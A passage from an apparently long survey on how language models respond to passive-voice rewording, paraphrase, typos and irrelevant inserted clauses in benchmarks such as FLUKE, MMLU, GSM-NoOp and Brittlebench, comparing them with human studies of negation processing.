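| Claude 3.5 | 15.8 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.5 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | 9.5 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
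| DeepSeek R1 | 15.8 | 15.0 | 11.3 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Average, passive | 26.2 | 9.8 | 7.7 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| Average, all changes | 11.1 | 10.5 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 2.9 |

On coreference, the passive voice had the highest average U of all seventeen changes, above even negation (24.4%). On the other four tasks, it did slightly less damage than the average change.

The order of two names is most likely to matter in coreference. If the passive reverses the order of the names while the pronoun still refers to the same person, a program that always picks the first person named would be right on exactly one version of every item. Its U would be 100%, compared with only about 18% on role swaps. Passives can therefore detect a reliance on position that role swaps mostly miss.

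T5 scored 41.1%, far below the 100% it would have scored by following that rule throughout, so it may have used position on some items and other evidence on the rest. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, at 26.3% and 30.5%, are not clearly better than BERT, whose 95% interval runs from 26.9% to 45.8%. GPT-5's 9.5% is clearly lower than T5's score and not much above its own 7.1% for spelling mistakes in the same task. Claude 3.5, which does not write out its reasoning first, matched DeepSeek R1, which does, so a model can get a lower score here without that step.

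### Whether the passive changes who "he" is

Some of the changed answers may be correct, because the passive can change who a pronoun seems to refer to without changing who did what. Readers of English tend to take an ambiguous pronoun as referring to the subject of the previous clause. In "Billy beat Tommy, and then he went home", most would say that Billy went home. In "Tommy was beaten by Billy, and then he went home", Tommy is the more natural choice.

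In other sentences, the pronoun refers to the same person in both the active and the passive. In "Tony helped Jeff as he needed help" and "Jeff was helped by Tony as he needed help", "he" is Jeff, because the person who needs help is normally the one who gets it. The coreference items come from KnowRef, a collection whose builders removed the gender and number cues that would otherwise identify the right person. The remaining clues are context and the names' grammatical positions, which the passive changes.

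FLUKE's blind relabelling is meant to deal with such cases, and it also removes items that annotators mark "Not sure". If most annotators now choose Tommy, the correct answer changes to Tommy, and a model that makes the same switch is marked correct. Items that narrowly split the annotators can remain, since a majority vote is enough to set the label.

It is less clear how well this process kept the labels of the passive sentences correct. For coreference, Otmakhova and colleagues report agreement and label-change rates for negation and role swaps but not for voice, so readers can't tell how many passives received a new label, or whether annotators relabelled them at all. If the old labels stayed in place, a model would have lost points for following the more natural reading.

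Bad labels are still unlikely to explain most of the effect. All eight models were tested on the same items and scored with the same key. The percentages correspond to 95 pairs. T5 got exactly one version right in 39 of them, and GPT-5 in 9. Bad labels could explain this difference only if T5 had resolved about 30 pronouns more naturally than GPT-5 did. It is more plausible that doubtful labels account for a few failures in every model's score, which could be a large part of GPT-5's nine.

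Researchers could avoid the problem by asking about the roles directly, with questions such as "Who won?", or by using only sentences whose context makes clear who the pronoun refers to.

#### The smaller effects

Telling GPT-5 that the text had been changed from active to passive voice did not affect its U on coreference, dialogue or mathematics, but doubled it on instruction following, from 6% to 12%. Otmakhova and colleagues suggest that the model confused the remark with the instructions it had to follow. With 100 items, the six-point increase could also be due to chance.

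Instructions are awkward to put in the passive. "Write a letter" has no stated subject, and its nearest passive, "A letter should be written", sounds more like a remark than an order. Even so, the average U of 9.8% is close to the 8.7% for punctuation changes, so most of the 9.8% probably reflects how unstable the models' results on this task are.

The answer to a mathematics problem usually depends on the quantities and seldom on the grammatical subject. On the passive-voice problems, Llama 3.1's U was 11% with 8 billion parameters, 2% with 70 billion and 6% with 405 billion. The smallest model was probably worse than the middle one, but four items are too few to show that the largest was also worse.

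### Rewording whole benchmarks

About 100 pairs per task are enough to detect a large effect, but not an effect of one or two points. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (February 2026) reworded far more questions and compared how much changes in grammar and changes in vocabulary lowered scores. They tested 23 models, from a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion, plus closed models such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

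The experiments used three benchmarks. MMLU has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The SQuAD sample has 1,000 questions with their passages. AMEGA has 135 open questions about 20 clinical cases, and a language model grades the answers against medical guidelines, awarding up to 50 points per case.

A parser selected the grammatical changes. It marked the subject, object and other parts of each main clause, and a program checked which of eight changes the clause allowed. Active to passive, for example, requires a subject and a direct object, and rules out "it" as subject and "have" as main verb. When several changes were possible, the program chose one at random, and Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the sentence. Besides the passive and its reverse, the list has three pairs:

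- moving a clause to the end or back ("That he left is odd", "It is odd that he left")
- moving a question word ("This shows which idea?", "Which idea does this show?")
- reordering a recipient ("She gave him the book", "She gave the book to him")

For the vocabulary changes, the same Llama model replaced words with synonyms, under instructions to keep the meaning and the technical terms. These are the average losses over the 23 models:

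| Benchmark | Measure | Synonyms | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | accuracy, in points | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD | word overlap with the correct answer (F1), in points | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA | guideline score out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

The grammatical changes lowered accuracy on MMLU by at most 2.4 points, and the loss was statistically significant for 19 models. These are drops in accuracy, so they are not comparable with U.

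#### Damaged terms

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface word patterns than on an abstract grasp of grammar. One of their examples suggests another cause for part of the synonym effect. An MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option is "Hierarchy of needs". In the synonym version, this becomes "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" becomes "Anticipation-benefit". The original phrases are names of theories, and the synonyms no longer identify them. A psychology student fluent in English could fail the new question. The version that changes the grammar instead moves Maslow to the end of a passive clause and leaves all four options intact.

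The SQuAD results are consistent with this explanation. For SQuAD, the researchers told the rewriting model not to change the answer phrase, and synonyms lowered scores by only a quarter more than grammatical changes did, compared with nearly five times as much on MMLU. However, the tasks also differ in that a SQuAD passage contains the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge from training. The researchers describe no human check of the reworded items, so it is impossible to say how much of the 7.72 points comes from questions whose meaning changed.

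The small loss from grammatical changes is also ambiguous, because a model can give the same answer to the active and the passive either by recognising that they mean the same thing or by ignoring grammar, as DA did on the entailed passives in HANS. MMLU questions rarely depend on who did what to whom, and someone who sees "Maslow", "motives" and "survival" in any order can pick the hierarchy of needs. A low loss on changes that preserve the answer is therefore weak evidence about whether models track roles.

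#### Model size and rankings

On MMLU, larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones. The correlation between the logarithm of model size and accuracy loss was 0.84 for synonyms and 0.72 for grammar changes. Kostić and colleagues take this as evidence that size can make models more fragile. Part of the explanation is that rewording can hardly lower the score of a model that is already guessing. On the original questions, Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7%, about what guessing among four options would give, and the smallest Gemma scored 13.3%. On SQuAD, larger models lost less accuracy from grammar changes, with a correlation of −0.79.

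Small losses can still rearrange a leaderboard if the models are close together. The researchers compared the rankings before and after with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and −1 if every pair reverses. Ignoring ties,

τ = 1 − 2 × (pairs that changed order) / (all pairs)

The 23 models form 253 pairs. After the grammatical changes, τ was 0.99 on MMLU, where about one pair swapped order, and 0.87 on SQuAD, where about 16 did. GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th to 9th on SQuAD. With synonyms, τ on SQuAD was 0.93, meaning about nine pairs swapped, so the grammatical changes altered the ranking more even though they lowered scores less.

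### Paraphrases compared with typos and stray characters

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, first released March 2026) found almost no difference between the effects of changing grammar and changing vocabulary. The study used GPT-4o to paraphrase the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in three ways, by changing the words, by changing the sentence structure, or freely. It also added typos, extra spaces, quotation marks and other noise. The table shows accuracy in the October 2026 version of the study and the points lost after four of the changes. A minus sign marks a gain.

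| Model | Original accuracy | Words | Grammar | Typos | Quotation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 4.28 | 1.87 |
| GPT-5 | 73.97 | 4.83 | 5.66 | 9.32 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.53 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 7.54 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 8.50 | 16.47 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.71 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 9.27 | 7.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 7.49 | 6.65 |
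| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67 | −1.92 | −2.37 | 7.08 | 10.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | −2.73 | −1.78 | 9.32 | 21.61 |

Averaged over the eight models, new vocabulary lowered scores by about 0.3 points and new grammar by 0.6. The large synonym effect on MMLU did not appear here, perhaps because the paraphrases were better. Three annotators rated GPT-4o's paraphrases 4 or 5 out of 5 about 98% of the time. This makes it more likely that damaged terms inflated the 7.72-point effect on MMLU, but the comparison can't prove it because the two studies used different models and shared only some of their questions.

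Romanou and colleagues give two possible explanations for the small effect of paraphrasing. The models may be robust to rewording, or GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by putting them into the standard, predictable prose that language models handle best. Both older Llama models did better on the paraphrases than on the originals, which favours the second explanation for those models. Paraphrases written by people would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

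GPT-5 is the exception, losing 5.66 points after grammatical changes. The loss varied across the six benchmarks, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 12.35 points. Grammar may have had little to do with it, since GPT-5 also lost 4.01 points when the prompt assigned it a persona and 3.68 when the researchers merely put spaces around punctuation marks. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so the results may not apply to the model in normal use.

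The comparison with typos needs care because the tests change the text by different amounts. The default setting gave each word a 50% chance of a typo, while a paraphrase rewrites the question once and keeps it readable. Fewer typos would have done less harm. The padding test added five characters to each end of the text, and using quotation marks halved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy even though the question's wording stayed the same.

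#### How often the same question changes outcome

Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in a model's results into two parts. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, across all questions and all their versions. Then

Var(Y) = V(item) + V(prompt)

V(item) is the variation between questions, some of which are harder than others. V(prompt) is the variation between versions of the same question. It is the average of p(1 − p) over all questions, where p is the share of a question's versions that the model gets right. p(1 − p) is zero if the model is always right or always wrong on a question, and 0.25 if it is right half the time.

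V(prompt) made up roughly half the total for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. The researchers treat these shares as upper limits because they ran each version once and can't separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs. The shares also combine paraphrases with typos, padding and other changes, so they don't measure sensitivity to grammar alone.

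### The evidence on voice alone

In the two benchmark studies, grammatical rewording usually lowers recent models' accuracy by a point or two at most, if the question remains answerable. FLUKE's results outside coreference are consistent with this. None of these results isolates the effect of the passive. Kostić and colleagues combine passives with seven other constructions, and *Brittlebench* lets GPT-4o restructure a sentence in any way.

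An average over several constructions can hide a larger effect from one of them. If a quarter of the changed MMLU questions contained a new passive and the other constructions didn't lower scores, then scores on the questions with passives would have fallen by about 1.64/0.25, or 6.6 points. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published averages don't rule it out.

The direct evidence is much more limited. HANS has 2,000 passive items and results for four now-obsolete models. FLUKE has about 100 pairs per task, and its newest model is GPT-5, from August 2025. The metamorphic tests by Cho and colleagues also covered voice changes, but their failure rate includes false alarms.

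HANS is also the only one of these three sources that reports separate results for passives that keep the original roles and passives that reverse them. The newer studies show how stable models' answers are when the meaning stays the same, but they don't test whether the answers change correctly when a passive reverses the roles. This would be easy to test on current models with HANS-style pairs, because templates can generate any number of sentences like "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor was paid by the judge", and the question "Who received the money?" has a definite answer for each. People misread some passives too, so the same items would need human scores for comparison.

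## Experiments with irrelevant sentences and clauses

Irrelevant insertions mainly test whether a model can tell which statements are relevant to a question. Researchers have inserted text ranging from four-word tautologies to whole chat histories, and how much this hurts performance depends heavily on what they insert.

### Near copies of the question

The sentence about Jeff Dean that misled a reading system in 2017 came from a four-step procedure. Jia and Liang illustrate the procedure with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

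1. A program turns the question into a different one by replacing nouns and adjectives with opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. It takes a false answer from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
3. About 50 grammar rules combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
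4. Crowd workers correct the English, and three others throw out any sentence that is ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

The decoy sentence was then added to the end of the paragraph. In the harsher version of the test, the program tried up to five sentences on each system and kept the one that lowered its score the most. The average F1 score of sixteen published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4 in this version, and to 46.6 with one sentence picked at random. People scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs, 79.5 in the harsher version and 89.2 with a random sentence. The random version gives the fairer comparison, because keeping the worst of several results also counts mistakes that the decoy didn't cause.

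The errors suggest that the systems relied on matching words in the question to words in the paragraph. For the four systems that Jia and Liang examined most closely, 96.6% of the new wrong answers came from the inserted sentence, compared with 27.3% for people. One of the systems, BiDAF, was more likely to keep the right answer if the original paragraph repeated the question's wording. Of the questions it still got right, 41.5% shared a run of four words with that paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. Inserting gibberish lowered scores even more than inserting sentences. A search program assembled ten-word strings from common words and words in the question, and these cut the four systems' average score to 6.7.

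The decoy's position also mattered. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on paragraphs with a decoy at the end, which raised its score on such paragraphs from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the decoys to the beginning and used new false answers, the retrained system scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to skip the last sentence and to reject a few names it had seen in training. All of these systems predate BERT, so the scores are out of date.

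### Statements that are true in any case

Decoys of this kind don't suit NLI, where premise and hypothesis are usually single sentences and a new claim could change how they relate. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, therefore added tautologies, which are true in every situation. For any hypothesis h,

h and (a tautology) = h

so the correct label stays the same. "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history" entails "The country's history has been turbulent", and it still does after someone adds "and false is not true".

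They tested six models of the time on the MNLI development set. The table shows accuracy in percent. Guessing among the three labels would give about 33%.

| | Original | "and true is true" after the hypothesis | "and false is not true" after the hypothesis | "and true is true" five times after the premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model on the originals | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 |
| Average of six models | 70.5 | 53.3 | 47.2 | 52.8 |

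The version with "not" lowered scores the most, as it would if models treated "not" as a sign of contradiction. But while models lost an average of about 23 points on that version, they also lost about 17 with "and true is true", which contains no negation. Most of the loss therefore came from something else, perhaps from extra words in the hypothesis that have no match in the premise. The best model lost more than any other on the version with "not", which may be partly because Naik and colleagues designed the tests around that model's errors.

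### An extra fact in a school problem

Tautologies are easy to spot, and people rarely write them by accident. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead inserted ordinary facts into mathematics problems from GSM8K. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. Just before the question, they added that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica, which doesn't affect the answer of 24.

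Their set, GSM-IC, has 58,052 problems built from 100 originals. Templates such as "The shoe size of [someone] is [number]" supplied the sentences, which always stood immediately before the question. Shi and colleagues varied the topic, the person and the size of the number. On a sample of 4,000 problems, OpenAI's code-davinci-002, prompted to write out its steps, fell from 95.0% on the originals to 72.4%. These are its scores for each type of sentence:

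| Feature of the inserted sentence | Accuracy if present | Accuracy if absent |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic as the problem | 63.1% | 80.7% |
| Person linked to a character, such as "Jeanne's father" | 68.3% | 76.6% |
| Number close in size to those in the problem | 70.2% | 74.6% |

Topic made the largest difference, but related text doesn't always hurt. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B the unfinished sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and the model's top continuations included "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russia and Russian came first, the top continuations shifted to words such as "Spanish". The added sentence showed what kind of answer was wanted, though it didn't contain the answer itself.

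Part of the drop in accuracy on GSM-IC may have little to do with distraction. Shi and colleagues built it from GSM8K problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. With the same prompt, code-davinci-002 scored 60.3% on a broader sample of GSM8K and 95.0% on the chosen problems. The model probably only just solved some of the chosen problems, so any change to the text could have turned those correct answers into errors. The study did not test a neutral insertion, which would have shown how many.

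The model solved every sampled version of only 6 of the 100 original problems. Each original appeared with about 40 different inserted sentences, so even a model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would solve all 40 for only about 13 originals in 100. When Shi and colleagues drew 20 solutions for each altered problem, at least one was correct 99.7% of the time, and a majority vote among the 20 raised accuracy to 88.1%.

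### A clause that invites a subtraction

The inserted facts in GSM-IC often concern someone else. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, instead wrote clauses about the things the model has to count. They called the set GSM-NoOp because the clauses require no operation. In the best-known problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average", and the question is how many kiwis he has.

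Oliver picks 2 × 44 = 88 kiwis on Sunday, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis from Sunday's total and answered 185. In many school problems, a phrase like "but five of them were" introduces broken or eaten items that the solver does have to subtract. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the models learned the subtraction from such problems. They also saw models treat the word "discount" as an instruction to multiply, whatever the context.

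The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the 25 models. The last column comes from a companion set in which the extra clause is relevant, such as a further price reduction for long phone calls.

| Model | No extra clause | Irrelevant clause | Relevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 63.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 30.0 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 93.9 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 94.3 |
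| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 95.4 |

The study became known for accuracy drops of "up to 65%". This figure is in percentage points and comes from Phi-3-mini, a small model whose accuracy fell from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test set to 18.0%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost about 15 points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that language models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally, but the last two columns show a difference between models. A program that turned every clause into an operation would do well on problems with relevant added clauses and fail all those with irrelevant ones, while a program that ignored every added clause would do the opposite. Phi-3-mini comes fairly close to the first program. o1-preview got most problems of both kinds right, so it must usually have distinguished relevant clauses from irrelevant ones. But the two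 sets use different clauses. A stricter test would change only the end of the clause, from "a bit smaller than average" to "eaten by birds", and check that the answer changes from 190 to 185.

Critics also disputed the study's statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between GSM8K and versions with new names and numbers are not statistically significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues. That dispute concerns drops of a few points on 100 templates and doesn't cast doubt on the much larger losses on GSM-NoOp.

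The four tests differ in several respects at once, so their scores don't show which feature of an insertion does the harm:

| Test | Inserted text | Position | Topic | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and Liang | One statement that resembles the question | End of the paragraph | Close to the question | Sometimes |
| Naik and colleagues | A tautology, once or five times | End of premise or hypothesis | Unrelated | None |
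| Shi and colleagues | One fact | Just before the question | Related or unrelated | Usually, similar or very different in size |
| Mirzadeh and colleagues | A clause that seems to call for an operation | In the story or the question | The objects or prices in the problem | Usually |

### Separating length, digits and suggestion

An insertion like the one about small kiwis makes the problem longer, adds a number and suggests a calculation. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (September 2026), Qu and Gomes separated these effects with two kinds of filler. The first repeats the irrelevant clause's number in a harmless description, with words such as "indeed" added where needed to match the clause's length. The second contains no digits. In the kiwi problem, the first could be "his basket has 5 stickers on it" and the second "his basket has some stickers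 on it".

Because Apple, where most of the GSM-NoOp team worked, had not released that set, Qu and Gomes made their own version. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each problem template, and they picked one by hand. They then ran Llama 3.3 70B on 5,000 problems of each type, once with an instruction to answer directly and once with an instruction to think step by step:

| Added clause | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
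|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 95.0% |
| Filler without digits | 23.7% | 94.1% |
| Filler with digits | 17.4% | 89.8% |
| Irrelevant clause that suggests an operation | 14.0% | 78.0% |
| Clause that adds a necessary step | 6.8% | 91.2% |

Filler without digits had no detectable effect, so extra length alone does not explain the failures when the added clause is fluent. Stray characters can lower accuracy by themselves, as the quotation marks in *Brittlebench* did. Filler with digits lowered accuracy by 6.7 points in direct answers and 5.2 points with written reasoning. The suggestive clauses lowered it by about 10 and 17 points, which is 1.5 and 3.3 times as much. The study reports the second ratio as about 2, but the ratio calculated from its accuracies is 3.3.

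Judging by the differences between the rows, the bare digits account for about 6 of the 10 points lost in direct answers, and the suggestion for 3 or 4. With written reasoning, the digits account for about 4 points and the suggestion for 12. Gemma 2 9B shows the same reversal. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the suggestion did more harm than the digits in both conditions, but the gap was much wider with written reasoning. Models that write out their steps seem to be fairly good at ignoring a stray number, but worse at ignoring one when the clause around it suggests what to do with it.

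This result complicates the claim that irrelevant clauses expose a reliance on surface patterns. If any extra number were enough to make Llama fail, the two clauses with digits would have caused equally many errors. The model responded to the clause's meaning, or at least to wording that often accompanies subtraction, and then wrongly treated the clause as relevant. Qu and Gomes locate the error at the stage where the model chooses its operations, and trace it to particular attention heads.

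When it wrote out its reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B lost 17 points to the suggestive clauses, about a quarter of the well-known 65-point loss in the earlier study. Differences between models explain only part of this gap, because the same version of Gemma 2 9B also lost less in the later study. Its accuracy fell 57 points in 2024, from 79.1% to 22.3%, and 30 points in 2026, from 85.9% to 55.6%. The two studies used different clauses and prompts. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved problems before each question, while Qu and Gomes used none. A loss measured with one set of clauses is therefore not a fixed property of the model.

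### Whether the clause is really irrelevant

People usually mention a fact because they think it matters. The philosopher Paul Grice analysed this expectation in 1975, and Naik and colleagues cite him when they ask whether their tautologies make the task harder for human readers. Irrelevant insertions are a more serious concern in school problems, where nearly every number normally has a use. Someone who reads that five kiwis were small may wonder whether to count them. On this view, the insertion makes the problem ambiguous, and a model that uses the clause has made a reasonable guess about what the writer wanted.

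The objection fits some problems better than others. Small kiwis are still kiwis, and nothing in the question excludes them. Another GSM-NoOp problem lists school supplies worth $291 at current prices and asks what Liam should pay now, "assuming" that prices were 10% lower a year earlier because of inflation. o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90. That answer is wrong because the question asks for the price "now", although "assuming" is an instruction to use the 10% figure.

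A third problem provides weaker evidence. Someone buys 10 loaves at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" 3 of the loaves and 2 of the muffins. The expected answer is $60, since a donation doesn't change the price paid. o1-preview and o1-mini compared the 7 loaves and 8 muffins that were left and answered $39. A person could well do the same, because the question makes the donation a condition.

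Sometimes the added clause changes the answer. In *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write the clauses and check them in several rounds. In one problem, Betty needs $5 more for a wallet. GPT-3.5 added that her grandparents later gave her another $2, which reduces the amount to $3. A later check caught this mistake, but only language models checked the clauses. Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell from 62.0% on GSM8K to 40.2% on problems with clauses that passed the checks. Any of those clauses that changed the answer would have added to the drop.

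Few of the studies gave the altered items to people. Jia and Liang did, and a random decoy lowered their readers' scores by 3.4 points. Naik and colleagues had three annotators label tautology items. The annotators agreed with the key on 91% of the items with "and true is true" after the hypothesis and 85% of those with the longer premise. Naik and colleagues give no agreement figure for "and false is not true", the version that hurt models most. Shi and colleagues, Mirzadeh and colleagues, and Qu and Gomes inspected their problems themselves and report no trial with human solvers. There are therefore no human scores for the suggestive clauses, where ambiguity is most likely.

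Indirect evidence suggests that ambiguity is at most part of the explanation. If models used the extra fact because they assumed that everything in a problem matters, permission to ignore it should have helped a great deal. Shi and colleagues added the instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions," which raised the accuracy of code-davinci-002 from 72.4% to 77.8%, recovering about a quarter of the loss. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed models eight solved problems in which the correct solution ignored such a clause. A person who had just seen these examples would have little reason to subtract the small kiwis, but Llama 3 8B did no better than before, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. These models were weaker than today's and may have been poor at taking such hints.

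### Reasoning models and longer insertions

Real prompts often contain far more irrelevant text than one clause, and two experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested larger amounts. *BanglaMATH* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2025) added one to four irrelevant facts, each with one number, to 60 school problems in Bangla. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, the two strongest of the five models compared, each lost about 20% in accuracy with two added facts. Gemini correctly solved one problem whose only solution is that Mintu has 10 toy cars and Sentu has 14. With the added fact that the boys had fewer than 25 cars in total, which is true of 10 and 14, Gemini changed its answer to 6 and 10, which breaks a condition in the original problem. The added fact has only one reading, so ambiguity cannot explain the error.

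In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (January 2026) tested seven reasoning models released in 2025. They added one of three things to the prompts of eleven existing tests: a random document, a random chat history, or a decoy that a language model had written for that question. The tests covered document search, reasoning, social bias and software tool use. They reported that average scores fell by about 8% to 81%.

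The upper figure owes much to the way Lee and colleagues averaged. They used the harmonic mean,

H = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

in which one score near zero pulls down the whole result. The 81% belongs to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model whose score on a simulated shop's customer service fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average of the same eleven scores, its fall is about 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fall with written decoys is 38% by the harmonic mean and 29% by the ordinary one.

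Mathematics suffered much less than some other tasks, at least in the strongest models. These are the scores of four models on AIME25, a set of competition problems from 2025:

| Model | No insertion | Random document | Random chat | Written decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
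| Qwen3 4B | 82.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 59.3 |

AIME25 has only 30 problems, so a difference of six points corresponds to about two of them. On MultihopRAG, one of the document-search tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 84.0 to 81.0 with a random document added and to 33.0 with a decoy written to resemble the question. A competition problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a model can ignore the rest of the prompt. In document search, the answer has to come from the supplied text, and a model can mistake the decoy for the relevant passage, much as models did with Jia and Liang's sentences in 2017.

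Lee and colleagues found that with distractors in the prompt, accuracy fell as the written reasoning got longer. Question difficulty alone could explain this pattern, since models write more about harder questions and get more of them wrong. Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, controlled for difficulty by drawing five answers to each question and comparing the shorter answers with the longer ones. They tested four small models that reason about images, and people verified that the distractors left the correct answers unchanged. Irrelevant sentences in the text of a geometry problem made the models reason for longer and lowered their accuracy. Irrelevant figures added to the picture also lowered accuracy, but the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

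## How human readers handle the same changes

A model's mistake on a negated or passive sentence is weaker evidence against the model if people make the same mistake. Psychologists have tested people on such sentences since the 1950s. They record how long people take, how the brain responds in the first half second after a word, and people's final answers. The three measures often lead to different conclusions.

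### Why negative sentences take longer

In a sentence-verification experiment, people read a statement such as "Seven is not an even number" and press a button for true or false. They usually take longer to judge negative sentences than affirmative ones. They judge affirmative sentences faster when they are true, but negative sentences faster when they are false. For example, people judge the false "A sparrow is not a bird" faster than the true "A sparrow is not a vehicle".

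Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983), in *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, set out the usual explanation, which has two steps. The reader first represents the affirmative "A sparrow is a vehicle" and compares it with what they know, then applies the denial. If a mismatch between the two nouns costs some time m and the denial costs some time n, the four kinds of sentence take:

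| Sentence | Truth | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A sparrow is a bird. | true | t |
| A sparrow is a vehicle. | false | t + m |
| A sparrow is not a bird. | false | t + n |
| A sparrow is not a vehicle. | true | t + n + m |

To look for the first step directly, Fischler and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people read and judged such sentences. They measured the N400, a negative voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word fits its context badly, as in "He spread the warm bread with socks". False endings produced a larger N400 than true ones in affirmative sentences, but a smaller one in negative sentences. For example, the last word of "A robin is not a bird" produced a smaller N400 than the last word of "A robin is not a tree", although only the second sentence is true.

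Fischler and colleagues concluded that readers deal with the negation only after they have understood the statement it denies. The brain responses alone don't require that conclusion, because "robin" and "bird" are closely associated, and the association could make "bird" easier to process even if the reader never formed the thought that a robin is a bird.

However, word association cannot fully explain the slower button presses. In *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks*, Rück and colleagues (2021) tested people on invented worlds of geometric shapes, for which nobody has long-standing associations, and the reversal still appeared. They also describe an earlier experiment in which people read a sentence such as "The star is not above the plus", saw a picture, and only had to say whether the sentence had mentioned both objects. People still responded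 faster when the negative sentence was false, so the effect doesn't depend on being asked to judge truth.

### Negation that somebody might actually use

Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, suspected that pointless denials, such as saying that a robin is not a tree, had caused the earlier result. They had 30 students rate sentences for truth and for how natural they would be in conversation, then kept the 120 most natural sets and the 120 least natural. Sentences like "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous" averaged 3.90 out of 5 for naturalness, while sentences like "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous" averaged 1.93. The students rated both kinds as true.

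Another group of students read the sentences one word at a time without judging them, and the analysis covered 24 of these students. In the natural sentences, false words produced a larger N400 than true words, with or without negation. "Safe" after "scuba-diving isn't very" produced about as strong a response as "dangerous" after "scuba-diving is very". In the unnatural negated sentences, true and false words produced similar responses.

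Readers of the natural sentences must have taken account of "isn't" within about 300 to 450 milliseconds of the critical word. If they had always started from the affirmative, "safe" should have been the easier ending in both versions. The experiment therefore shows that people don't have to represent the affirmative first, though Nieuwland and Kuperberg acknowledge that they may sometimes do so. They also note that pairs like "robin" and "bird" are probably more strongly associated than "bulletproof vests" and "safe". Their natural and unnatural sentences were about different things, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a suitable context on a given sentence. Yoon and colleagues cite both brain studies as support for the view that people retrieve the original meaning first, although the second is evidence against it.

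Later work suggests that the order of the steps depends on the task. *The Processing of Negation and Polarity*, an overview by Dudschig, Kaup and colleagues (2021), describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues with questions, answers and pictures. People showed the two-step pattern when the question was "Is the apple peeled?" and the answer was "It isn't". When the question was "Which one isn't peeled?" and the answer was "The banana", they were simply faster and more accurate on true answers. Apparently, people can work with a negation directly when the question already contains it.

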